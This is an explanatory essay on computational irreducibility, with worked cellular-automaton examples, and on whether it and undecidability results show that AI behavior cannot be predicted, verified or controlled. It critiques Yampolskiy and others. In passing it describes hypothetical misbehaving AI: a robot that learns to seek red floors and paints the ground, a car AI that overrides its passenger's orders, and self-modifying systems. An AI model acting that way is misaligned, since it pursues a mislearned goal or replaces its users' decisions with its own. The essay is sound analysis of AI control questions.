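# Computational irreducibility and the argument that AI behavior is unpredictable

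## What computational irreducibility means and how much of it is proved

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram proposed that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with much less computation than the processes themselves use. The idea entered the debate about AI because the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cited it in "Unpredictability of AI" (2019), where he argues that nobody can predict every action of a system smarter than people.

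Science has long relied on shortcuts, which are methods that find the outcome of a process with much less computation than running the process would take. For example, an astronomer can use a formula to calculate where an idealized planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its positions in the years between. Wolfram claims that a great many systems, some of them with very simple rules, have no shortcut, even for someone who knows their rules exactly.

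### Three rules and one black cell

Most of Wolfram's evidence comes from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change in steps according to one fixed rule about neighboring cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next color depends on its present color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible color combinations, and a rule sets the next color for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's number is its eight next colors read as a binary number. In what follows, row 0 is a single black cell on an endless white background.

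Under rule 254 a cell becomes black if any of the three cells above it is black. The pattern gains one black cell on each side per step, so row n is a solid bar of 2n + 1 black cells. To learn the color of a cell in row one million, one only has to check whether it lies within a million places of the center.

Rule 90 also has a formula, although its pattern looks much harder to predict. The new cell is the left neighbor XOR the right neighbor, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. After a hundred steps the pattern consists of triangles inside triangles, which Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, contrasts with the disorder of rule 30. Every number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and XOR is addition that records only whether the sum is odd or even, so the black cells in rule 90 mark the odd numbers of Pascal's triangle. Nersissian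 (2026) proves in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* that the cell x places right of center in row n is black exactly when n + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(n, (n + x)/2) is odd.

A theorem of Édouard Lucas lets us find the parity of that large number without computing it. C(n, k) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary expansion of k also occurs in that of n. For the cell 40 places right of center in row 1000, k = 520 = 512 + 8 and n = 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Both 512 and 8 occur in the expansion of 1000, so the cell is black. Running the rule to row 1000 would have taken about a million cell updates.

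Rule 30 adds the center cell to rule 90's formula, so the new cell is left XOR (center OR right). These are the first five rows of each.

```
            rule 90         rule 30

row 0          1               1
row 1         101             111
row 2        10001           11001
row 3       1010101         1101111
row 4      100000001       110010001
```

The center cell of row 4, for instance, has 0, 1 and 1 above it under rule 30, so its value is 0 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1. Anyone can compute further rows by hand this way, but nobody knows how to find a later cell in the column without working through the rows before it. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the first billion cells of the center column never settle into a repeating cycle and that 500,025,038 of them are black, very nearly half. He tried statistical tests, data compression and neural networks on the column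 and found no regularity. In arithmetic modulo 2, which tracks only whether numbers are odd or even, the rule for neighbors p, q, r is p + q + r + qr. All the difficulty comes from the product qr, because without it the rule becomes rule 150, for which mathematicians have a complete algebraic theory.

### Wolfram's principle

In a historical note, Wolfram dates the explicit concept of computational irreducibility to 1984. A year later he published "Undecidability and intractability in theoretical physics". *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites that paper for the conjecture that most systems allow no jump to the nth step without going through the earlier ones. The best-known statement of the idea is in Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), which says that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the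 evolution of the system itself". Wolfram applies the idea widely and suspects that human trains of thought are also irreducible.

In the book, Wolfram derives irreducibility from a broader thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behavior is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. To predict a system reliably, a forecaster (a brain, a computer, a body of mathematics) has to reach the outcome before the system does, so it would need to be a more powerful computer than the system. If both are equally sophisticated, the forecaster must work through about as many steps as the system.

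The principle is a thesis, not a theorem. "Almost every" and "obviously simple" have no exact definitions, and the support for the principle consists of examples. One impressive example is Matthew Cook's proof that rule 110, another of the 256, is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. Wolfram takes the principle as a strong reason to expect that rule 30 is universal too, but he has no proof and sees no obvious route to one.

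A second gap would remain even if the principle were true. Two systems can each imitate the other without being equally fast at everything. Wolfram himself points out that universality guarantees only that some starting row will reproduce a given computation. It doesn't determine what happens from one particular starting row or how much work a particular result takes, and a claim about shortcuts concerns both.

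### Chaos, randomness and undecidability

Computational irreducibility is easy to confuse with chaos. In a chaotic system, prediction fails for lack of information, because small errors in what we know of the starting state grow until the forecast is worthless. Rule 30 starts from one black cell, which is known perfectly, and is hard to predict because of the amount of computation required. A chaotic system can also have a formula that gives its later states directly. The map that sends x to 4x(1 − x) is a textbook case of chaos, yet from a start of sin²θ its value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ).

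Randomness is also distinct from computational irreducibility. In the strict sense, a string of digits is random if no description much shorter than the string produces it. Rule 30's center column is far from random in this sense, because one line of text giving the rule and the number of rows can describe a billion cells. The column does look random in the looser, statistical sense, but so do some sequences with easy formulas. For example, in the decimal 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the whole numbers in order, every block of digits appears as often in the long run as any other block of the same length, yet a short calculation gives the nth digit. Passing statistical tests is therefore weak evidence that a process has no shortcut.

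Undecidability concerns questions with no limit on the number of steps. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

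Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behavior has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. Suppose an algorithm could, and suppose a program that never produces an answer lacks the property (otherwise, work with the opposite property). To learn whether some program P stops, write a new program that first runs P and then behaves like a program known to have the property. The new program has the property exactly when P stops, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, and programmers often do.

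The nth row of rule 30 is decidable, because running the rule n times produces it. Irreducibility concerns how much computation that answer requires. Wolfram treats undecidability as what irreducibility becomes when a question has no time limit, such as whether a pattern will ever die out. But Turing and Rice proved their undecidability theorems without his principle of computational equivalence, and neither theorem establishes how much computation is needed to find any cell of rule 30.

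### What mathematicians have proved

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, a standard result of complexity theory, implies that some functions a machine can compute in about n² log² n steps cannot be computed by any machine limited to a fixed multiple of n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye use it to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n. Their theorem resembles Wolfram's race, but it concerns a universal machine across everything one might run on it, and the functions in the hierarchy theorem are artificial ones constructed for the proof. Neither result applies to a particular automaton started from a particular row.

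To say what it would mean for such an automaton to be irreducible, Zwirn and Delahaye had to repair the intuitive definition. One could demand that every method of finding row n pass through all the earlier rows. This is too strict. A program might compute a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last one, and it would then count as an escape although it had saved nothing. So they allow for near copies:

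- Let T(n) be the number of steps that the most efficient program needs to write out rows 1 to n in order.
- A program *approximates* this enumeration if, on its way to row n, it writes down data r₁, r₂, … in order, and one fixed helper program can recover row i from rᵢ at a cost that is negligible next to T(n)/n, the average cost of a row.
- The automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that finds row n, for every n, approximates the enumeration.

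They prove that no program can then find the nth row more than a constant factor faster than the enumeration does. The proof takes any program that finds row n and inserts the helper after each rᵢ. The enlarged program writes out every row, so it needs on the order of T(n) steps. The helper's runs together take a negligible fraction of T(n), so the original program must also need on the order of T(n) steps.

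This definition makes the concept precise. It requires that no method be faster and also that every method retrace roughly the same path. Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 30, rule 110, the factorials and the nth prime number as candidates, but leave open the problem of proving that any explicit object qualifies. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn tightens the definition but still calls Wolfram's claim a conjecture. The later version also assumes that a fastest program exists for the task. Manuel Blum showed that some contrived problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones. Zwirn expects natural problems to have one.

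Caveats in the 2011 paper limit what even a proof of irreducibility would show. Irreducibility is a property of an unbounded family of outcomes, such as row n for every n. It makes no sense to call a single row or event irreducible, because a trivial program can print it. That program is useless to someone who does not yet know the outcome, but a proof of irreducibility would not establish how hard any one row is to find.

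The other caveat is that irreducibility limits the number of steps, not the time they take. A new computer can predict an old one without any shortcut by running the same program faster. Wolfram's desktop machine, handling many cells in each operation, produced the first 100,000 cells of rule 30's center column in under 0.4 seconds, although computing them directly takes around ten billion cell updates. Constant-factor speedups like this, however large, are compatible with irreducibility. Even the growth rate depends somewhat on the machine. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a string of length l is a palindrome, which takes order l² steps on a one-tape Turing machine and order l on a two-tape machine.

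### The third Rule 30 prize problem

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about rule 30's center column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least order n computational effort. The third question is directly about irreducibility. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, and Wolfram knows of no method whose effort grows as a smaller power of n. He also notes that most lower bounds anyone can prove are nearly trivial, such as the log n steps it takes to read the digits of n.

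A "yes" to the third question would imply that the column never becomes periodic, because a repeating column takes little computation. Even that weaker claim is unproved. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. In September 2026 Condrey, in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever becomes constant from any finite starting pattern of black cells. The next case, period two, is open, so mathematicians cannot yet rule out that the center column will eventually alternate between black and white forever, though nobody expects it to.

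Wolfram calls a predictable feature of an irreducible process a pocket of reducibility. Rule 30, if it is irreducible, has such pockets along its diagonals. Nersissian's *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives formulas for them. By these formulas, the cell seven places in from the right edge of row n is black exactly when C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) is odd, which can be checked from the binary digits of n using Lucas's theorem. This doesn't give a similar shortcut for the center column, because its cell in row n lies n places in from the edge, so each new row needs a new formula, and the formulas grow quickly. Before compression, the formula for the 20th diagonal has 105 terms and the one for the 44th has 64,939. This growth is suggestive, but Nersissian warns that it proves no lower bound on the work needed to compute a center cell. Nersissian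 treats the third prize problem as unsettled and considers any improvement on n² to be of interest.

A "yes" would exclude only methods that take fewer than order n steps, so there could still be methods much faster than running the rule, which takes order n². For the billionth cell, running the rule takes around 10¹⁸ updates, while a method of order n would need about 10⁹ steps, a billion times fewer. Wolfram's formal version of the question is slightly stronger. A "yes" to it would also exclude order n, but would still permit n log n, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps. A program that fast would be a shortcut by any ordinary standard. Zwirn and Delahaye set rule 90 aside as reducible because of the same saving, from order n² to order n for a whole row. Wolfram concedes that his threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

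## Yampolskiy's argument that a smarter AI cannot be predicted

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" what an intelligent system will do to achieve its final goals, even when we know those goals. Under this definition, a system is still unpredictable if we can foresee most of its actions, or the result but not the steps leading to it.

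Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and then, in one sentence, presents as a similar result Wolfram's principle that nobody can predict complex behaviors of programs "without actually running those programs". He treats this conjecture as established and leaves out the pockets of reducibility that Wolfram expects to find within irreducible processes. His next sentence extends unpredictability to any physical system that can be mapped onto a Turing machine. That claim is too broad, because some Turing machines are easy to predict, such as one that prints 0 and stops.

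### The proof and its premises

The proof itself is four sentences long and proceeds by contradiction. It has three premises:

1. Whoever can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions can make the same decisions.
2. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.

If a person could accurately predict the superintelligence, then by the first two premises that person would be as smart as it is. This contradicts the third premise, so no person can accurately predict it.

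Premise 1 is almost obviously true for decisions like chess moves, because someone who knows which move the machine will play can play it too. It is less obvious when time matters. A team that needs a year to work out what an AI decides in a second could not replace the AI in a negotiation, however accurate its forecasts were. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that a forecast that arrives after the event isn't a prediction, although developers could sometimes make the AI wait for the forecast before acting.

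Premise 2 has more serious problems. A person with a copy of the AI's program could run it on the same input, read off the decision and then make that decision, without becoming any smarter. The best reply is that the proof concerns people without such help, and that the person and the copy together are as smart as the AI, as the premise requires. This reply preserves the premise but leaves the theorem with much less practical interest, since people who predict complicated systems nearly always use computers.

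A weaker mind can also predict some of a stronger mind's decisions unaided. If a grandmaster is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner who knows the rules can predict it with certainty without being as good at chess. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only if "the same decisions" means all of them, or at least all the difficult ones. On that reading, the contradiction shows only that no person can predict every decision, which is compatible with a person predicting 999 out of every 1,000.

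Yampolskiy seems to intend this weaker conclusion. His definition includes the word "consistently", and he added the subtitle *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent* to the journal version (Yampolskiy, 2020). His examples fit it too, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers did not know what it would play on every turn, only that it would try to win.

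Yampolskiy could add that the decisions we fail to predict will probably be the ones where greater intelligence matters most, such as a strategy nobody has thought of, and that one of those might be enough for a catastrophe. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the proof, which doesn't show which decisions we will fail to predict. They could be trivial. For example, if two moves both give checkmate, a beginner may see that the machine is about to win and still be unable to tell which move it will choose.

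Premise 3 is true by definition, but the definition compares the AI with individual people. Thousands of researchers with good instruments might predict what none of them could predict alone. Yampolskiy could extend the definition to compare the AI with all of humanity and its computers. The proof would then cover those researchers too, but fewer systems would count as superintelligent.

The proof also applies to people. If a doctor is smarter than a patient, the same three steps show that the patient can't predict all the doctor's decisions, yet patients have good reasons to trust doctors. To explain why AI is a special case, Yampolskiy needs the size of the gap in intelligence to matter. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to this gap. His proposed measure is Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation.

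Bayesian surprise doesn't match Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair learns nothing about the coin from the next toss, so the Bayesian surprise is zero even though the toss is unpredictable. The rule of thumb also has exceptions. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, according to which an AI less competent than people could still be unpredictable if it searched among options that people find hard to handle.

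### Two separate arguments

The proof does not use computational irreducibility. It would work equally well if the superintelligence chose its actions by a short formula that people were not clever enough to discover. The paper therefore contains two independent arguments, one from the intelligence gap and one from irreducibility.

The intelligence gap limits only forecasters who are less intelligent than the system. The proof does not rule out perfect prediction by another AI of equal ability. Irreducibility, where it holds, limits every forecaster, including the system itself. An AI whose deliberation had no shortcut could learn its own decision only by deliberating. Irreducibility also does not depend on intelligence, since rule 30, the standard candidate for it, has none. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that chaos similarly limits any intelligence, however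 high, although the statistics of a chaotic system may remain predictable.

The two arguments also require different evidence. The intelligence-gap argument applies only if the system is smarter than the people trying to predict it. Applying irreducibility would require showing that the system's computation has no shortcut, which nobody has done even for rule 30.

Yampolskiy's later presentations tend to combine the argument from greater intelligence with computational irreducibility. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2026), a summary of one of his talks, he argues that computational irreducibility suggests we cannot forecast a smarter agent's actions without running it, often until it is too late for safety. But irreducibility would be an obstacle whether or not the agent was smarter than we are, and the argument from greater intelligence does not depend on Wolfram's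 idea.

### From "Safer AI" to a permanent ban

In 2019 Yampolskiy wrote that unpredictability does not exclude "better-than-random statistical analysis", and he reviewed several things that others expected to be able to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thought that a superintelligence would probably begin to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. Yampolskiy concluded that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible but that we can still strive for "Safer AI", because we can make some predictions about the systems we design. His claim that completely safe AI is impossible assumes that complete safety requires predicting every action, which the proof doesn't establish.

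Three years later, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) again argues that safer AI is the best we can hope for, but now calls this insufficient when the survival of humanity is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, on the grounds that a solution for the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. But even if nobody can control that system, people may be able to control others, and he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". When classifying narrow AI systems, he also says that controlling deterministic ones is "theoretically solvable". This is hard to reconcile with an appeal to irreducibility, because rule 30 is completely deterministic.

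Part of Yampolskiy's case against control would hold even if we could predict everything an AI does. He imagines a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under the most literal kind of control, the car stops in the middle of the highway. At the other extreme, the AI doesn't wait for orders and drives to the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout. People who keep control can give foolish or malicious orders, but they lose control if the AI decides for them.

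His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, combines these themes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seminar notice from the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, describes the book as a mixture of technical analysis and philosophy that ends with existential risk. In a 2026 interview with the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy drew a much stronger practical conclusion than he had in 2019. He compared safe superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever hacks it. He argued that a pause would not be enough and that general superintelligence should be permanently banned.

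The standard of never slipping up connects the modest theorem to the drastic policy. If a single bad action is fatal, being unable to predict even a few actions is alarming. But the theorem doesn't establish that standard or show that any of the unpredicted actions will be bad.

### The prediction problem

In an essay for a contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a more useful target than predicting every action. They ask whether anyone can predict that running a given AI will lead to one of some set of acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. They call this the prediction problem and consider it more fundamental than alignment, the problem of giving AI systems values that match ours.

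Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that whether we can rely on an AI's good goals instead of predicting its behavior depends on what a goal is. If a goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, knowing the goal requires predicting the behavior. If the system learns its goal in training, we can't be sure which goal it learned. They describe a robot trained to find the red square in a labyrinth that instead learns to seek red floors, and starts painting the ground once it has access to paint. An explicitly programmed goal would solve the problem, but the most promising AI systems don't have one.

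They then argue that the prediction problem may have no solution, at least if we want certainty:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent agent would act safely, the agent could run the algorithm on itself and so predict, with certainty, the results of its deliberation about such actions.
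3. So there is no such algorithm.

The argument requires the algorithm to be simpler than the agent, since otherwise the agent might be unable to run it. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that deliberation is irreducible, because it assumes that weighing the reasons is the only way to reach the result. The paper offers no proof of this assumption and relies on its intuitive appeal.

Even if deliberation is irreducible, the conclusion doesn't follow. A chess program's code considers only legal moves, so its choice is certain to be legal before the search begins, even though the search is needed to find out which move it will be. Similarly, a safety algorithm would have to establish only one feature of the agent's decision, and premise 1 is plausible only for the decision as a whole. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a general agent, unlike a chess program, will have harmful options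 among those it considers. That describes the engineering problem well, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

They concede that their argument doesn't apply to probabilistic forecasts, such as a person's highly confident prediction that she won't decide to have ice cream for dinner. But they doubt that such forecasts will be good enough for AI, because nobody knows how to prove their margins of error. They also take the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby to mean that a system controlling an AI would have to share the AI's structure and so might be just as dangerous. This seems too strong, since a thermostat controls the temperature of a house with a model of the house that consists of little more than one number.

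### Undecidability and its scope

Other arguments rely on Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, both of which are proven, unlike Wolfram's principle. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount a version that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. An AI could run an arbitrary program and start to hurt people if that program ever stops. A method that could judge the safety of every AI would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

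Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), a group led by the computer scientist Hector Zenil, use a similar construction to support a much larger claim in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They describe an AI agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose answers settle down only if the machine stops. No algorithm can decide for every such agent whether its answers will settle down. They extend this result to any agent based on a language model and conclude that AI behavior is unpredictable, irreducible and uncontrollable, and that misalignment is inevitable.

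The construction doesn't support those conclusions, because it shows only that no single method works for all agents, including ones deliberately tied to a halting problem. A given agent may still be predictable, and an agent may behave well even if nobody can prove that it will. The paper also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any AI capable of general intelligence will meet true statements that its formal framework cannot prove. It doesn't follow that the AI will do harm when it meets one.

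As a remedy, they propose having many different AIs compete. They argue that if the AIs are independent, the probability that all of them become harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. But the probability that at least one becomes harmful rises, so the remedy works only if the others can stop it. With ten independent AIs that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, and the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

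Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the general objection with a calculator. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, because someone can write a program that does so only if some Turing machine halts. Engineers still build reliable calculators, because they don't have to judge every possible program and can design one whose correctness is easy to check.

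Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) base a proposal on this objection in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable, but point out that engineers could build infinitely many provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require every such AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

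In a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this works for one fixed system at a time. An exhaustive search can in principle check a fixed finite system, although it may take impossibly long. But a general AI will modify itself, Gumbau Mezquita argues, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration it might become. By a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can even list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

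The preprint also models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least some safe programs unsafe and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

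But this inference again moves from a claim about all programs to a claim about each program. For example, a program might print 0 whatever its input, and a modification rule might make each successor print a number one higher. The behavior never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that every version will print a number and stop. The proof holds even if, as the theorem assumes, the same rule would ruin other programs. The relevant question is whether the developers can prove something about the sequence of systems they plan to run. Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this objection, conceding that an unverifiable system need not be unsafe and that the theorem no longer applies if engineers restrict the permitted modifications enough.

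*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a preprint from November (Großmann, 2026), makes a more careful claim, based on results about how hard it is to verify AI systems. For neural networks made of ReLU units, a very simple kind of artificial neuron, checking even simple properties is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. They are evidence against a general procedure that could certify alignment under open-ended conditions.

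Großmann also gives a better reason than undecidability to worry about the few actions that can't be predicted. People use AI systems so often that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times in a billion uses, and a single failure can spread if AI systems copy themselves or influence one another. This supports Yampolskiy where his proof is weakest, by explaining why predicting nearly all of a system's actions might not be enough. But the argument is about failure rates, which developers can measure and reduce.

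The reply about scope shows that verifiable AI is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a powerful one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the burden of proof on developers. Language models with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so developers would have to show that harmful behavior never depends on the outcome of an arbitrary program. Engineers might be able to show this if they assembled an AI from proven operations, as Melo and colleagues suggest. Today's leading models are trained rather than assembled this way, and nobody has such a proof for them.

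## Whether trained AI systems are irreducible, and what running them first can show

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers, which do arithmetic with parameters, numbers adjusted during training. In *Beneath the Tokens*, Sah (2026) ran speed tests on a small Gemma 4 model, which has 42 layers and about 4.5 billion effective parameters. The model uses the same 42 layers to choose every token, whether the token completes a nursery rhyme or a proof.

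Irreducibility concerns how the work grows as a process continues. The work per token doesn't grow, apart from some extra arithmetic for reading a longer text, so irreducibility hardly arises for a single token.

Long outputs are different because the model produces them in a loop. It adds each new token to the text and runs again, much as a cellular automaton computes each row from the last. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the answer can depend on a long chain of steps. If someone asks a model to work out rule 30 row by row and it makes no mistakes, predicting the last cell it writes is as hard as predicting rule 30, so the output is irreducible if rule 30 is.

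Even so, there is a shortcut for predicting the model's output when it computes Rule 30. The rule takes two logical operations per cell, while a model with 4.5 billion parameters does roughly nine billion arithmetic operations per token. Anyone who knows the model is computing Rule 30 can run the rule directly, with less than a billionth as many operations. It is much less clear what shortcuts exist when a model gives advice or plans a project, and nobody has proved a leading language model irreducible.

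### Wolfram's case for unpredictable AI

In his July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram argues that machine learning puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" that seem to meet the training objectives. He thinks the result is very unlikely to be a mechanism that people can understand, so some of the irreducibility could always "spurt out" and make the system behave in a way nobody expected. He compares neural networks to trained wild animals, whose behavior one can never be sure of.

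This is plausible, but Wolfram supports it with an analogy to very simple programs rather than measurements of trained networks. He also argues more generally that if we could foresee everything a program would do, we could write down the answer and would have no reason to run it. A program worth running must therefore do something we can't foresee, and he expects that a program that does one such thing will tend to do many.

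The first step is true in an ordinary sense. An accountant uses a spreadsheet because she doesn't know the total of a thousand invoices. But she knows that the result will be their total and that the spreadsheet won't send the invoices to a competitor. Safety depends much more on knowing what kinds of things a system will and won't do than on knowing its exact output. Wolfram partly accepts this, since he says that programs often contain some irreducibility that stays controlled enough for them to do what people want.

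In interviews and talks, Wolfram has presented unpredictability as something people must accept if they want AI to be useful. He told the magazine Reason that people could restrict an AI until it did only what they could predict, but that then "it can't do very much" (Mangu-Ward, 2024, *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*). How much usefulness an AI loses depends on the restriction. A coding assistant that has no way to delete backups loses very little.

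In the same interview, Wolfram said that language had turned out to be easier to predict than people thought, but that neural networks do poorly on irreducible processes in nature. If he is right about language, much of what a language model writes should be fairly easy to predict, at least for another language model.

Wolfram is fairly relaxed about the AI behavior that remains unpredictable. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future* (2023) summarizes a November 2023 talk in which he compared living among AIs we don't understand to living with nature. Hurricanes happen occasionally, he said, and with AIs "some crazy thing will happen" occasionally too. But a new kind of AI has no record comparable to the centuries of past storms that are a good guide to how bad the next hurricane can be.

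### A matter of degree

In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park uses irreducibility to criticize interpretability research, the branch of AI safety research that tries to understand neural networks from their internal workings. He argues that a future general AI and its environment will plausibly form an irreducible system, as he thinks ecosystems do. The most efficient way to predict the AI's behavior in an environment would then usually be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internals in detail would be too slow to keep people safe. He cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a predictive model of the brain, as a cautionary example.

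Park's evidence, like Wolfram's, is mostly analogy. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience replied that networks are much easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every value inside a network, change any of them and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Park answered that better access doesn't remove irreducibility. That is true, but his argument holds only if the irreducibility also covers the facts safety researchers want to know.

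Another commenter thought the argument proved too much, because we make many useful predictions about people from their goals and habits. Park agreed, but replied that predictions based on an AI's internals would not be guaranteed to hold in an unfamiliar environment. A further comment pointed out that Park had switched between "likely to be valid" and "guaranteed to be valid". Hardly any science offers guarantees. Simplified models in chemistry work quite well in new situations, while those in ecology often work badly, and it is hard to know in advance which interpretability will resemble. The comment concluded that irreducibility obscures more than it clarifies, because it treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property when it is a matter of degree.

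In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) uses technical analysis to reach a related conclusion, that irreducibility can establish that prediction is impossible only by the strictest standards. Wolfram could reply that the yes-or-no distinction between reducible and irreducible processes is mathematically real, since a true shortcut saves a growing factor of computation as a process gets longer. But the developers of an AI have a finite system and want to know how much accuracy they can get for a given amount of computation. Irreducibility doesn't rule out a forecast that is right 95% of the time and takes 1% of the computation needed to run the system, which would be extremely useful to them.

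Engineers already make forecasts of roughly this kind to speed up language models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens of a large model, which then checks all the predictions in one pass. Draft models typically have 1–5% as many parameters as the large model, according to *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026).

The check compares the two models' probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

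- If the draft model guesses "no", the large model always accepts, because it considers "no" at least as likely as the draft model does.
- If the guess is "yes", it accepts with probability 0.7/0.9 and otherwise writes "no".

"Yes" then appears with probability 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.7, as it would if the large model had worked alone. The large model accepts 80% of the guesses (0.7 + 0.1), which is the overlap between the two models' probabilities. A worse draft model would lower the acceptance rate but, as *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, would not change the distribution of the final text.

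In Sah's tests, the draft model guessed two tokens at a time. Each check produced an average of 2.37 to 2.60 tokens, depending on the task, and one of these always came from the large model. The large model therefore accepted about 69% to 80% of the guesses, and it generated text about twice as fast as it did alone. For a much larger model, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90% for one extra token.

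These rates are good evidence that predictability comes in degrees. A small computation gets most of the next tokens right, but nobody knows which ones until the large model has checked them. The large model still has to process every token, though it saves time by processing several at once. Many draft models also get help from the large model, because they use its internal state as an input.

The guesses get worse further ahead, which *PARD-2* (2026) calls "distant-position degradation". Even if the large model accepted each guess with a constant probability of 80%, it would accept ten in a row only about 11% of the time and a hundred in a row about twice in ten billion attempts. This method will therefore almost never predict a long text exactly, although two texts can differ in many words and still give the same advice.

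The acceptance rate can also be high when no one could have known the next word. If both models assign equal probability to the same two words, the large model accepts every guess, even though the word is chosen at random. This may help explain why, among the four kinds of text compared in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026), chat had both the most uncertain next tokens and the highest acceptance rate.

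The main weakness of this evidence for safety is that it counts all tokens equally. A draft model could correctly predict every token of a long plan except the one that names the wrong bank account.

### Running a copy first

Even if the only way to learn what an irreducible process will do is to run it, developers can run a program before its output matters. If they give a copy of an AI the same input a day early, the copy's output is a forecast of the original's. Irreducibility means only that this forecast takes about as much computation as the original run, which may cost a few cents for a single answer from a language model. Nobody can copy a hurricane or a brain, so in this respect AI is easier to predict than the natural systems Wolfram and Park compare it to.

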